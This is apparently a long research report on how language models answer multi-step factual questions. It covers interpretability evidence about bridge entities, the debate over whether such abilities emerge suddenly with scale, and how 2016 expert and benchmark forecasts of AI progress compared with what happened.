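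In 82% of the examples, the intermediate answer either ranked first or second among all possible tokens in some layer or never reached the top ten. The models could do well without it appearing. Across the tasks, how clearly it appeared explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy.

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model can sometimes learn a direct route from the start to the answer. Language models represent every token as a vector, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in space. For some tasks, the same shift takes the model from any starting item to roughly the right answer:

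v(answer) ≈ v(start) + d

In this formula, v(start) and v(answer) are the vectors for the first item and the final answer, and d is the shift for the task. For example, similar shifts lead from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo. If one shift covers both hops together, the model need not compute the bridge entity first. The researchers fitted a shift for each task on 100 examples and measured how well it worked on the rest. Tasks where the shift worked better showed weaker signs of an intermediate answer. How well the shift worked accounted for 65% of the differences between tasks in the strength of those signs, and other models with up to 13 billion parameters gave similar results.

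A direct route from films to their directors' birth years is plausible. Titles carry a lot of information about when a film came out, and directors tend to be of similar ages when they work, so a single shift may get close to the right year. The researchers also fitted the shift only to the first token of the answer, which may be just the opening digits of the year. The model may therefore not have needed to identify the director and then retrieve the full birth year.

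Failing to find the director with the logit lens is weaker evidence than finding it, because the model could represent the director in a way that the lens cannot detect. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore repeated the analysis with a form of Patchscopes and also altered hidden states directly, and both supported their conclusion. However, their prompts give ten examples and then only "Cape Fear", without the word "director", and the model might behave differently when a question names each relation. The study shows that correct answers do not always require a bridge entity in models of this size. Larger models store more associations and may use direct routes more often, but nobody has measured that.

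### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If the sequence in *Hopping Too Late* holds for longer chains, the bridge entities should become readable one after another, with the final answer last. *Layer-Order Inversion* tests this on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four hops. It uses only questions that a model answered correctly and whose separate facts it could also recall.

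The researchers found the expected order for two-hop questions, but it began to break down in longer chains. The table gives the average layer at which Llama 3 8B's hidden states first revealed each entity. The researchers looked for the first bridge entity at the name that starts the chain, and for the answer at the last token of the question.

| Length of chain | First bridge entity | Final answer |
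|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

If the fourth fact was readable before the first, the model is unlikely to have worked through the four facts in order. The result for GPT-J-6B is less clear. On four-hop questions, its final answer appeared at layer 9.5, well after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4. The answer did appear before the bridge entities became readable at the last token, but only 42 questions met the conditions for this test.

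The researchers think that models recall many possible answers early and select among them later. As a model reads a question, the wording so far makes certain answers more likely, and the early layers recall some of these before the model has found every bridge entity. Attention in later layers then selects the answer that fits best. The researchers compare the early recall to intuition. They think the orderly two-hop sequence is the most common path through this process.

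A question that ends by asking for a continent has only a few possible answers, so its last words alone could make "Europe" readable in an early layer. Patchscopes can also produce a well-known entity by accident when a hidden state contains little information. After the researchers filtered out doubtful readings, the four-hop answer still came first in Llama 3 8B.

They also tested whether the early answer mattered by corrupting individual hidden states and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J-6B, corrupting early hidden states at the end of the question did more damage than corrupting those at the starting entity, especially in longer chains. The same corruption at the end of the question did much less damage in Llama 3 8B. Llama showed the clearest reversal in order but depended less on the early answer, so it is risky to conclude from the order alone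 that it skipped the steps.

Both models are small by current standards. The researchers did not have the computing power to test a 70-billion-parameter model, and they do not claim the pattern holds at every size. The stronger model relied less on early guesses, and larger models may rely on them even less, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Why the second fact needs practice

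Timing cannot be the only obstacle, because in the experiment with invented facts, forcing Llama 3 8B to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second did not help it combine them. Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) offer a further explanation, based on a small Transformer they trained from scratch. It learned to combine facts only when it had been trained to use the second one as a second step.

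The researchers built an artificial world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. The eight-layer model saw all the facts in training, along with 273,600 two-hop combinations. The researchers excluded 5% of the facts from all the combinations, so the model learned those facts only individually. At first, it memorized the combinations it had seen, and the final answer became readable before the bridge entity properly formed. With more training, the bridge entity appeared at layer 5 and the answer after it, and the model began to solve new combinations.

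Two different facts can lead to the same entity. For example, Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, and the Macintosh went on sale that year. To test whether the model represented such an entity the same way each time, the researchers took the hidden state for it from one fact and put it into a question that had reached it through another. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later the answer usually stayed right, and this shift came at about the same time as the model began to solve new combinations of facts. A shared representation lets the model use what it has learned about 1984 whichever fact led to the year.

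A shared representation was still not enough if the model had seen the second fact only by itself. This is because of what the upper layers learn from single facts, such as the fact that the United States hosted the 1984 Olympics.

1. When the model learns this as a single fact, its input contains "1984" and "host". The lower layers look up "United States", and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output token.
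2. In the Johansson question, the lower layers are busy finding 1984. The upper layers now have to look up the host themselves.
3. If the fact has never been a second step in training, the upper layers have never had to do this, so they fail.

Two tests support this explanation. In the first, a linear formula could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the one at layer 5 for single facts, which suggests that the upper layers did little more than convert that state. The formula worked much worse for two-hop questions. In the second test, the researchers stopped the last three layers from using attention to retrieve information from the preceding token. Accuracy hardly changed on single facts but fell to nearly zero on two-hop questions.

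If this explanation is right, there are two obvious fixes. One is to train the upper layers directly on the facts they lack, giving them hidden states as input instead of tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found that it helped considerably, but it adds another stage of training. The other is a looped architecture, which replaces the upper layers with a second pass through the lower ones. Any fact the model can look up on the first pass is then also available on the second.

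| Facts already practised in other combinations | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Only the second | Over 80% | 97% |
| Only the first | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Neither | Almost 0% | 84% |

An appendix gives lower figures for the looped model, about 80% where only the second fact had been practised and 60% where neither had. The size of the improvement is uncertain, but even the lower figures are far above zero. Looping also made the hidden state of a bridge entity much more like that of the same entity when it appears as ordinary input. Their similarity rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 0 means that two vectors are unrelated and 1 means that they point in the same direction.

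The looped model also worked on real facts from Wikidata, though less well. On questions where neither fact had appeared in a combination during training, a GPT-type version scored 66% and a Llama-type version 62%. To get enough combinations, the researchers chose a densely linked part of the database centred on 100 people with many links, and trained on 7.2 combinations per fact. Earlier research had found that ordinary models solve new combinations only when this ratio is above about 5.4. The ratio is roughly 0.5 in the data behind 2WikiMultiHopQA.

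Looping, back-patching and a written chain of thought all send an intermediate result through layers that would otherwise not have processed it. Written steps seem to be the most effective. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained to write out the bridge entity scored nearly 100% on the hardest group of questions. An ordinary Transformer can reuse its layers as often as it needs to by writing out its steps, which helps explain why language models came to answer multi-step questions without a new architecture.

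Findings from an eight-layer model may not apply to one with dozens of layers and trillions of words of training text. A large model could store the same fact at several depths, and its training text will have used popular facts as second steps many times. It should then fail mostly on facts that rarely appear as second steps. To test this, researchers would need to know how often each fact appears as a second step in a large model's training data.

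Anthropic's research offers some evidence that newer models do represent bridge entities in a reusable form. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a refinement of the logit lens that measures how changing a hidden state affects what the model is likely to write, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. In models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, this method reveals a small set of active concepts that the model is not writing about. When the researchers suppressed these concepts, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in this set, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. Recalling a simple fact does not depend on the set.

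We would expect that if the later layers could apply many different second steps to the same bridge entity. But the method mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are unreliable in roughly the first third of the network. France is also a favourable example, because models combine facts far more reliably when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year.

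## Did the ability come gradually or suddenly with scale?

The ability came partly gradually and partly suddenly. As models grew, their accuracy on single-fact questions rose fairly steadily. That alone can make scores on multi-step questions stay low for a long time and then climb steeply. But writing out the steps helped only models above a certain size. Skill at combining known facts has improved more slowly, and in one family of models it did not improve between the two largest sizes.

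Researchers still disagree about how sudden any of this was, partly because the shape of the curve depends on how they score the answers.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its scale. The usual measure of error is the loss, which depends on the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p

A model's loss on a token is 0.69 if it gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that this average falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data or computation, and that measurements of the trend span more than seven orders of magnitude.

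A developer can therefore train a few small models and predict the loss of a much larger one, but not which questions it will answer. Suppose that only 100 tokens in a million-token text depend on joining two facts, and a larger model raises the probability of the right token there from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average over the whole text falls by 0.00045. A model could go from failing at two-hop questions to answering most of them, and the loss curve would show no visible change.

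Models with the same average loss can also have different abilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on other tasks.

### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Wei, Tay and their co-authors call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph, performance stays close to chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. A forecaster who extended the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise.

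Arithmetic is a standard example of sudden improvement with scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a large jump between the two biggest models in the GPT-3 family. On three-digit addition, Berti and colleagues give accuracies of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Another example is MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

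A prompting method can also be emergent if it doesn't help, or even does harm, until the model is large enough. Wei and colleagues list chain-of-thought prompting on StrategyQA as an example, and it first helped in the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. This fits the earlier results on that benchmark, where written steps helped the largest model most and made the smallest one worse.

These thresholds can shift. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, did well on MMLU with a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, though it used about as much training computation. The far smaller LLaMA-13B later outperformed GPT-3 on the same benchmark because its developers had trained it on more text and filtered it better.

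One case in the list resembles the debate over multi-step questions. In the Word in Context benchmark, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt contained one solved example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training task might be responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM then beat chance without that change when it was scaled to 540 billion parameters, so the failure had depended on scale.

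### Jumps that come from scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the reported jumps came from how researchers scored the answers, and explained this with a simple mathematical model.

1. As a language model grows, its probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly.
2. A task requires n tokens, such as the digits of a sum, and an answer counts only if all of them are right.
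3. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of a correct answer is about pⁿ.
4. For a long answer, pⁿ stays near zero until p is high, and then rises quickly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) examined whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the whole answer had to be right, the largest model seemed to gain the ability suddenly. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size.

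Larger tests also showed that the small models had been slightly better than chance all along. If a model gets each digit right 30% of the time, for instance, it will get a five-digit answer right 0.24% of the time. On a test with 100 questions, it would usually get none right.

The pattern was similar in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that many of the claims were based on. More than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the expected text, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. On some multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities it gave to the options. By choosing a suitable score, they could also create apparent jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any.

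### The arithmetic of a chain of facts

The same calculation applies to multi-step factual questions, with steps in place of digits. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets two steps right with probability p² and four steps with probability p⁴.

| Accuracy per step | Two-step questions | Four-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
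| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

When accuracy per step triples, accuracy on two-step questions rises ninefold and accuracy on four-step questions rises 81-fold. Most of the improvement on four-step questions comes when accuracy per step is already high. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about 5 percentage points, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 42. Someone who tested a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 would have seen it fail almost every four-step question, although it was much closer to succeeding than the score suggested.

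Yes-or-no questions can make early progress even harder to see. If the model guesses whenever it gets a step wrong, its scores on four-step questions would be about 50%, 53%, 62% and 83% for the four rows of the table. The first two are hard to tell apart from guessing, particularly in a small test.

The calculation assumes that getting one part of an answer right is independent of getting the others right, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true even for digits. Facts are often related too. Suppose a model gets every fact right about half the singers in a test and every fact wrong about the others. It gets 50% of single facts right, but it also gets both dates right for 50% of questions like the one about Ella Fitzgerald, rather than the 25% that independence would imply. Accuracy on multi-step questions would then rise less steeply than in the table.

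A more serious problem is that a model can know both facts and fail to combine them. If c is the share of such questions that it answers correctly, and it gets the others wrong, then

score = p² · c.

If c is the share of two-step questions a model answers correctly when it knows both facts, the compositionality gap is 1 − c. With a constant gap of 40%, the two-step score would rise from 0.05 to 0.49 as accuracy per step went from 0.3 to 0.9. The score would rise steeply even though the model had become no better at combining facts. If c is zero, as it roughly was in Balesni and colleagues' experiment with two invented facts, learning more facts does not raise the score.

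The simple arithmetic therefore works best when models write out their steps, as GPT-5.4 did on four-hop questions. It is less reliable for latent reasoning, where it overestimated Gemini 3 Pro's score on Greenblatt's four-hop questions.

### Jumps that remain under other scoring

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks where small models scored close to chance, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling as model size increased. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps. Jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right, and the scoring of final answers could not explain why the quality of intermediate steps rose above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues have a reply on classification, since picking an option is also all or nothing.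 With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes the score on that question from 0 to 1.

Berti and colleagues also object that counting wrong digits may be a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They add that some graphs look smooth because the vertical axis is logarithmic, even though accuracy rises from below 10% to nearly 100% between the two largest model sizes. On a few tasks, including translation from French to English, jumps remained even when researchers gave partial credit.

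Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) examined factual knowledge more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On TriviaQA, which mostly tests single facts, scores improved smoothly from the start. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for which the models wrote out their steps, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

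Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU, which should have revealed any steady hidden progress. This probability also stayed at chance level until the loss reached about the same point. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved earlier, but the researchers argue that this does not always mean a model is getting better at the task. None of the benchmarks consisted of two-hop factual questions, so the results only suggest that models might store facts steadily and begin to succeed later at tasks that build on those facts.

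A third explanation is that chance affects whether a model learns an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small Transformers on addition and tested them on longer numbers than any they had seen. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually.

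Laboratories usually train only one large model of each size, so they would not see the chance of success rise gradually. If that chance is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes, a single run at each size might fail at the two smaller sizes and succeed at the two larger ones, which would look like a sharp threshold. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of runs when they used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

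They found a similar split in 80 versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, after resetting the last layer and training the model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around chance or better. Much of this difference came from whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. The experiment shows that a small change in training can decide whether an ability appears, but it does not show how often this happens when a company trains a large model from scratch.

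Results look smoother when many models are pooled. In an analysis described by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that usually defines emergence, and on some of the harder ones scores fell beyond a certain model size. But if different families of models improve suddenly at different sizes, pooling them would still produce a gradual curve.

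Some tasks also require a minimum number of layers, and a model with fewer cannot do them, however researchers score it. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task of this kind, with harder versions requiring more layers. Latent reasoning over a chain of facts may have a similar limit, because the model has to find each bridge entity early enough to use it in a later layer. A lack of layers cannot explain every failure, since models with enough layers for some two-hop questions fail on others.

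Sudden improvement can also happen while a single model is being trained. According to Berti and colleagues, Abramov and colleagues added facts to a real-world collection until a model began to solve new multi-hop questions long after its training loss had stopped falling, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. The model's size did not change, so the result concerns the amount and variety of training, as in Zhang and colleagues' small artificial world.

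*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. For multi-step factual questions, both sides can be partly right. Smooth progress on single facts may produce a steep rise in complete answers, but the rise is real for anyone who needs a complete answer. A system that finds Scarlett Johansson's year of birth and then names the wrong country is of little use to them.

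### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

Press and colleagues found in 2022 that the compositionality gap did not shrink as models in the GPT-3 family grew. Larger models knew more facts, but the share of known facts they failed to combine stayed about the same. Better recall alone could therefore explain their improvement on multi-step questions.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found a different pattern in newer models. They tested two families of open models at several sizes and compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which could reason for up to 2,000 tokens.

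| Comparison | Gap in the smaller or ordinary model | Gap in the larger or reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 41% | 31% |

In both open families, each increase in size helped less than the one before. The gap in Llama 3 fell by an average of less than 4 percentage points per doubling over the almost nine doublings from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It did not fall at all between 70 billion and 405 billion, but size was not the only difference there, because the 405-billion-parameter version tested had extra training in following instructions.

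These figures are an imperfect guide to factual questions because they combine four tasks with 100 examples each, and two of the four involve arithmetic or translation instead of a chain of facts. A model's overall gap could therefore shrink just because it got better at arithmetic. On the SOCRATES test, which used only factual questions, latent composability improved only marginally with scale.

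On a wider set of 18 tasks, the gap for Llama 3 3B ranged from 20% to 100%. Across these tasks, the share of examples where the model could do every step did not correlate with the share where it could also answer the combined question. For this model at least, performance on the separate steps of a task did not help predict how well it would combine them.

The larger reduction for o4-mini suggests that learning to reason in writing can matter as much as a large increase in size. But the reasoning models could write out intermediate steps, while the ordinary models received examples that gave only the answers, which encouraged them to answer immediately. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about latent reasoning. Even with written reasoning, o4-mini failed on 18% of the questions for which it could do every step, so better recall alone would not have removed the remaining errors.

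### Larger models on artificial tasks

Scale also helped with artificial tests of compositional ability, including a later version of SCAN, a test that small recurrent networks had failed. *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* (Hosseini, Vani and colleagues, 2022) tested four families of models on turning English sentences into commands or database queries, with up to ten solved examples in the prompt.

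They measured a different gap from the one that Press and colleagues had introduced. It compares a model's accuracy on familiar kinds of combination with its accuracy on new ones:

relative gap = (familiar − new) / familiar

For example, if accuracy is 50% on familiar combinations and 30% on new ones, the relative gap is 40%. On GeoQuery, a benchmark of database queries, larger models had a smaller relative gap in all four model families.

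On SCAN and on CFQ, a set of questions to translate into a database language, every model family except OpenAI's Codex scored almost zero. Scale raised Codex's accuracy on new combinations in SCAN from about 2% for the smaller of its two versions to about 16% for the larger, but the relative gap, meaning the share of accuracy lost on new combinations, was similar for both. Giving Codex more examples narrowed the gap on GeoQuery and CFQ but widened it on SCAN.

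These results count against the view that neural networks cannot improve at such tasks without a new architecture. They are weaker evidence about multi-step factual questions, because the prompt contained the pieces the models needed to combine. A closed-book question also requires the model to recall those pieces.

### Predicting a task score from smaller models

The most direct way to predict a large model's score is to test smaller models and extend the curve. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why this often fails on multiple-choice questions. It traces each question from the model's raw probabilities to the final score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

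Suppose the question is which country hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics. A small model gives "United States" a probability of 0.02 and "Soviet Union" 0.01, so it picks the right option. A larger model gives them 0.05 and 0.06, so it picks the wrong option even though its probability for the right one is more than twice as high. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

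The effect was large on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions. For about 90% of questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation. That share fell to about 40% when the probability was measured relative to the other options. Converting the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the relationship further.

Using the continuous Brier score did not restore predictability, although three of the researchers had shown in their earlier paper on emergence that this score could remove apparent jumps. A smooth curve for a whole benchmark is evidently not enough to predict results on individual questions. Schaeffer and colleagues think it may be possible to find scaling laws for the wrong options too, which would make these scores easier to predict.

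Other methods try to avoid the problem. Gadre and colleagues found that trends became clearer when they averaged dozens of benchmarks, but an average can't show when a model will master a particular kind of question. The results of Du and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict the loss first and then the score from the loss. This can work once scores have started to rise, but it is hard to tell from models still above the threshold loss where the rise will begin.

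Berti and colleagues also list PassUntil, which samples answers from a model until one is correct and so can measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. It would help with long chains of facts, where a small model might succeed only once in several hundred attempts. But a lucky guess would also count as a success, so the method is more useful for questions with many possible answers than for yes-or-no questions.

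For multi-step factual questions, forecasters could also use the formula score = p² · c to predict recall and combination separately. Recall is easier to predict because the trend on TriviaQA is smooth. The evidence on combination is much less consistent across model families and kinds of bridge entity.

Any such prediction also assumes that people will keep using the models in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by an international group of experts, gives the example of adding large numbers. Models improved at this sharply when researchers prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew. PaLM's gain on StrategyQA also came from step-by-step prompting, and a curve based on smaller models that answered immediately could not have predicted it.

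Bengio and colleagues conclude that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably even when overall performance improves steadily. They report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and don't yet know whether the new methods will make them easier to forecast.

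## How did forecasts of language-model progress compare with what happened?

Forecasters mostly underestimated how well language models would do on tests of knowledge and mathematics, sometimes by a wide margin. Forecasts about simple factual questions were more accurate. In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would answer these better than experts by about 2023, and a later review judged that this had happened roughly on time. The same researchers overestimated progress in robotics and some games. None of these forecasts was specifically about multi-step factual questions, so they are indirect evidence of how surprising that ability was.

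### What researchers expected in 2016

The forecasts closest to this report's subject come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, responded in May and June 2016. All had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The survey asked each researcher when AI would be able to do each of four tasks, chosen at random from a list of 32.

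Three of the tasks involved answering questions, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives their full wording. In the first, a system had to search online to answer "any 'easily Googleable' factoid questions posed in natural language" and do so "better than an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)". The examples were the name of the poisonous substance in oleander and the number of lizard species in Great Britain.

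The second task had the same conditions but used open-ended questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave. The third required only "good answers" to factual questions with no definite correct answer, such as what causes the demographic transition (the fall in death rates and then birth rates as a country develops).

Half the researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. To combine the two sets of answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found when the average reached 50%.

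| Type of question | Even chance, all answers combined | Median years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual | 7.2 years (2023) | 3, 5 and 10 | 50%, 82.5% and 99% |
| Open-ended factual | 9.8 years (2026) | 5, 10 and 15 | 50%, 65% and 90% |
| No definite answer | 10 years (2026) | 4, 10 and 17.5 | 40%, 70% and 90% |

The survey's forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. Researchers asked to name a year gave AI an even chance of answering simple factual questions by 2021, while those asked for probabilities gave it an even chance by 2026. Whether AI was early or late therefore depends partly on which group's forecast is used. The samples were also small, with 38 to 47 people answering about each of these tasks.

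### Did AI reach the three milestones?

Levermore (2023), in a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had reached all three question-answering milestones by February 2023. The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, do it within a year. Levermore therefore counted anything publicly achieved by early 2023 as feasible by early 2022, about five and a half years after the survey. By that measure, answering simple questions became feasible at about the time expected by the researchers who named years, and answering the other two kinds did so roughly four years sooner than they expected.

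He described his verdicts as somewhat subjective, and the wording leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

- "Any" question could mean every question, in which case a single mistake is enough to fail.
- An expert with a search engine will rarely get an easily searchable question wrong, so a system can hardly be more accurate. It can easily be faster, but the survey does not say whether speed counts.
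- The system has to find its answers on the internet. GPT-3's high score on trivia in 2020 doesn't count, because it answered from memory.
- A laboratory might have been able to build such a system years before anyone did.

The third milestone is the easiest to accept because it involves no comparison with experts. The first is plausible for questions like the one about oleander.

It is unclear whether multi-step factual questions, such as the one about the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980, count as "easily Googleable". If they do, early 2023 looks too early a date for models to beat experts on any such question. Even in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro got about a third of the FRAMES questions wrong when it could search in several rounds. FRAMES also tests other skills, so this result doesn't settle the matter, but it makes the earlier date hard to defend.

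### The same questions in later surveys

AI Impacts asked about the same tasks again in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. In October 2023, eight months after Levermore had judged all three question-answering milestones met, the researchers surveyed still gave dates for them, and gave each at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

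The paper's chart orders the tasks by how much earlier their forecast dates became between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The order implies that the date for simple factual questions moved slightly earlier and the dates for the other two tasks moved later, even though ChatGPT had come out between the surveys. Perhaps many researchers had a demanding standard in mind and did not think the new chatbots met it. Asking people how many years remain also encourages them to name a future date.

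Grace and colleagues also report that, of 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey, forecasts had moved later for 15 and earlier for only three. The comparison probably excluded question answering and so can't show growing pessimism about it. The 2016 paper's main chart included exactly 18 of its 32 tasks, and the three question-answering tasks were not among them.

A separate survey in 2019 is not directly comparable. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it asked when someone would have achieved a milestone and made it public, which would be later than when a laboratory could have done it. It also described some tasks differently.

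AI Impacts ran its survey for the fourth time in December 2024 and published the results, based on answers from 1,580 researchers, in September 2026. The answers were more than 18 months old by then, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) points out, and may have been out of date because the field moves so quickly.

### How accurate was the 2016 survey overall?

Levermore scored all 32 forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened:

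Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The researchers scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

The forecasters would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone earlier or every milestone later. Multiplying all their timelines by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both figures), and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Levermore also estimated that the forecasters had expected about nine of the milestones by then, while he counted ten as met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

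This agreement hides large errors in both directions. Researchers had given eight of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by then, but Levermore judged that only four were. The other four were beating the best players at StarCraft II, beating the best players at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Of the 24 tasks that researchers had given less than an even chance, Levermore judged six feasible, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, and the two harder kinds of question answering. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

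For question answering alone, the forecasts were much less accurate than the overall score suggests. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the researchers had given. This makes it 50% for simple questions and 10% for each of the other two, so their Brier scores are

(0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

The average for the three is 0.62, three times the overall figure. Rounding makes the forecasts score worse. Drawing a straight line between the researchers' answers would give about 14% for open-ended questions and 20% for questions without a definite answer. Those two forecasts would then score 0.74 and 0.64, still far worse than always saying 50%. These scores all assume that Levermore was right to count the milestones as met.

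Other people have disagreed about milestones that sound easier to judge. One required a system to beat professional game testers at every Atari game. *Atari early*, a forum post, discusses it as a milestone reached ahead of the forecast, but Levermore counted it as unmet in 2023.

The same problem affects forecasting websites. In December 2016, Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, opened a question about the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a system must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Users gave a 33% chance of significant progress in the 2018 contest (*2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, Metaculus, 2016), but the site resolved the question as ambiguous, so nobody could score the forecast.

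### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to judge, because the forecaster gives a number and a date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a forecasting contest with Hypermind, a company that runs such competitions for prize money. Participants predicted the best published scores on several benchmarks for each of the next four years.

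The two benchmarks that tested language models were MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, and MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 13% | About 50% |
| MMLU | About 57% | About 68% |

The forecasters had expected the MATH score to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. They had not expected models to pass 50% until 2025.

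The jump came from Minerva, a Google model announced at the end of June 2022, just before the deadline. Google started with PaLM, which scored about 9% on MATH, and trained it further on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva solved about a third of the problems by writing out its steps. When it attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer, it reached 50%. A forecaster who knew exactly how large models would be in 2022 could still have missed most of this gain, because it came from further training and a better way of using the model.

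Some of the contest's forecasts were too optimistic, so forecasters were not simply underestimating all AI progress. On a test of recognizing small images altered to fool the system, they expected a score of about 70%, but the best result was about 67%.

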